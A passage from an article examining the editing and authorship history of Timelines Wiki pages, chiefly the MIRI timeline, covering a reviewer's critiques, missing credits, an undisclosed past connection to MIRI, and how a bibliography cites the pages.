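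Naik similarly complained that too few individual rows mentioned how a new initiative turned out, which matters because a reader may see only one row. For example, the row announcing the Visible Thoughts Project doesn't mention that MIRI shut the project down in May 2024. Some older rows already include later events. The 2008 row on OpenCog, an open-source AI project that MIRI helped to fund, mentions that Ben Goertzel, who directed MIRI's work on it, would step down as research director in 2010.

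In one case, the missing outcome may not have been well documented publicly. The older copy has four rows on MIRI's plans to relocate. In the last, from July 2021, MIRI decides to stay in the San Francisco Bay Area for the time being. Naik believed MIRI had since closed its offices and become a remote organization, but he didn't know whether there was good public information about this.

Naik also found many of the details "a bit LLM-y", meaning that they sounded as if a large language model such as ChatGPT had written them. He described a "triumphalist PR tone" and too much telling instead of showing. For example, a 2024 row on MIRI's submissions to government consultations ends with the claim that "this proactive engagement highlights MIRI's strategic involvement" in AI governance. By contrast, a 2004 row reads, in full, "The first version of the Wikipedia page for MIRI is created." Naik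 thought that in most cases the problem was tone rather than substance, and he didn't accuse Hith of using a chatbot. The conflicting dates in the 2024 rows are a more serious weakness than the tone.

One of Naik's examples of a poor detail probably wasn't Hith's work. The row on a February 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and MIRI's staff is mostly about a planned expert panel to review research on subjects such as nutrition. Naik suspected that the writer had chosen the panel only because it was the first of five points in MIRI's first answer. The row's source has a retrieval date of July 4, 2017, so Rice most likely made that choice. According to its heading, the December review followed Hith's latest work but looked at the timeline "holistically as well", so its criticisms may not all concern Hith's work.

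The confusing "Big picture" table also began before Hith. In the older copy, 2009 falls in four of the eight periods, because the table mixes the terms of MIRI's leaders with longer trends such as the annual Singularity Summits. The row for Michael Vassar's presidency has no details. Naik proposed splitting the table in two. One part would have a row for each of five leaders, describing the state of the organization when they took over and when they left, and the other would cover changes that didn't line up with anyone's term. He also wanted an explanation of SL4, a mailing list important in MIRI's early days, and perhaps something on a former employee's later controversies. His suggested sources for the controversies included Reddit gossip.

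Naik acknowledged that some of this work might not fit into Hith's "remaining time", and that he or somebody else might do it in a future expansion. He didn't specify which items. The MIRI talk page has no ticks, crosses or replies like those Sanchez put beside Naik's comments on Our World in Data, so a reader would have to compare versions of the timeline to find out what Hith finished.

### The credit line and Naik's earlier work for MIRI

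The credit line in the older copy is "The initial version of the timeline was written by Issa Rice." The same note about Rice's use of Git as on the AI safety page follows, and no other contributor is named. The copy can't be earlier than September 10, 2024, and it still has the "2015–present" row that Naik asked Hith to change at the end of that month. So it includes some rows that are probably Hith's without crediting Hith, though somebody may have added a credit since. The notice at the top was also out of date, giving November 2021 as the end of focused coverage although the table had 16 rows for 2022 to 2024. Most likely nobody had yet revised the text around the table.

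Further down, the list of missing items has a note about MIRI's changing approach to paying for contract work. The note includes Naik's opinion that MIRI would no longer pay for "the work I did with Luke", because its research had narrowed to mathematics. Luke is presumably Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015. So Naik, who reviewed the MIRI timeline and paid for much of the writing on the wiki, had once done work that MIRI sponsored.

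This is a reason to read the page's praise of MIRI with some care, particularly the statement that Muehlhauser would get credit for "significantly turning MIRI around". Its three references are a post by his successor, one of Muehlhauser's own comments, and a comment by a LessWrong user. But two of them were retrieved in the summer of 2017, which suggests that Rice wrote the statement. The table also covers a theft of more than $118,000 from MIRI and Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about its technical research. In 2024 Naik was pushing Hith toward a less flattering account. The connection doesn't seem to have softened the page much, but the page should disclose it near the credit line. It currently appears only in an example in a to-do list.

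### How other people cite the timelines

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, which supplies dates for several of these pages, lists Timelines Wiki's page on MIRI under Rice's name alone and dates it June 30, 2017. That was a week before the note about years with hardly any events, so the table was much smaller then than it is today.

Stafforini's entry for Timelines Wiki's page on AI safety also lists Rice as the only author and gives the date as July 25, 2017. But its abstract is the page's notice that focused coverage runs until November 2022, so Stafforini, or whatever software he uses, must have copied it from a version at least five years newer than the date in the citation. By then Naik had considerably expanded the page, as Rice had said publicly in early 2021. Anyone who copies the citation credits Rice for Naik's work, though this isn't Rice's fault.

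The EA Forum, the discussion site where Naik advertised for writers in 2016, has a reference entry on MIRI that cites the timeline differently. Its edit history appears to show a change from "Rice, Issa (2017)" to "Rice, Issa et al. (2017)", with the words "updated 19 June 2022" added. The change adds 39 characters and removes nine, which matches an edit on June 24, 2022 by a user called Pablo. Pablo is probably Stafforini, in which case he has credited the same page in two ways. The second is better because readers can see from it that other people contributed and roughly which version he saw. It still doesn't name those people, and he couldn't have found their names in the page's credit line.

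### Authors of other timelines

Stafforini's bibliography also lists Timelines Wiki pages on other subjects. Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* is dated March 12, 2017, and Jesse Clifton's *Timeline of animal welfare and rights* is dated March 13. If the dates are right, the wiki was already in use that March, the month Naik's Wikipedia project ended.

Clifton had published a timeline on the same subject on Wikipedia in April 2016. Somebody may have copied it to the new site when the project was collapsing, in which case the text could include edits by Wikipedia volunteers as well as Clifton's own writing. Stafforini's entry is evidence that Clifton wrote the page on Timelines Wiki. The earlier Wikipedia article alone doesn't establish that. Similarly, Alex K. Chen's paid timelines of Reddit and Uber were Wikipedia articles, so they alone don't establish that Chen wrote for Timelines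 Wiki.

Sebastián Sánchez also wrote *Timeline of mercy for animals* (2018), about a nonprofit that investigates factory farms. Stafforini writes the name with accents and Naik leaves them out, so a search for Sanchez's timelines may need both spellings.

The clearest case of shared authorship is Louis Francini's *Timeline of wild-animal suffering* (2020), which Stafforini lists under "Louis Francini et al." Francini wrote the original in 2018 and later updated it. Mati Roy and a contributor called Blue made major contributions, and Naik and Rice made minor ones. After one reader pointed out that Richard Dawkins was missing, Francini added a row for Dawkins's book *River Out of Eden*. Francini also added a fund that supports work on wild animals to the summary after another reader noticed it had been left out.
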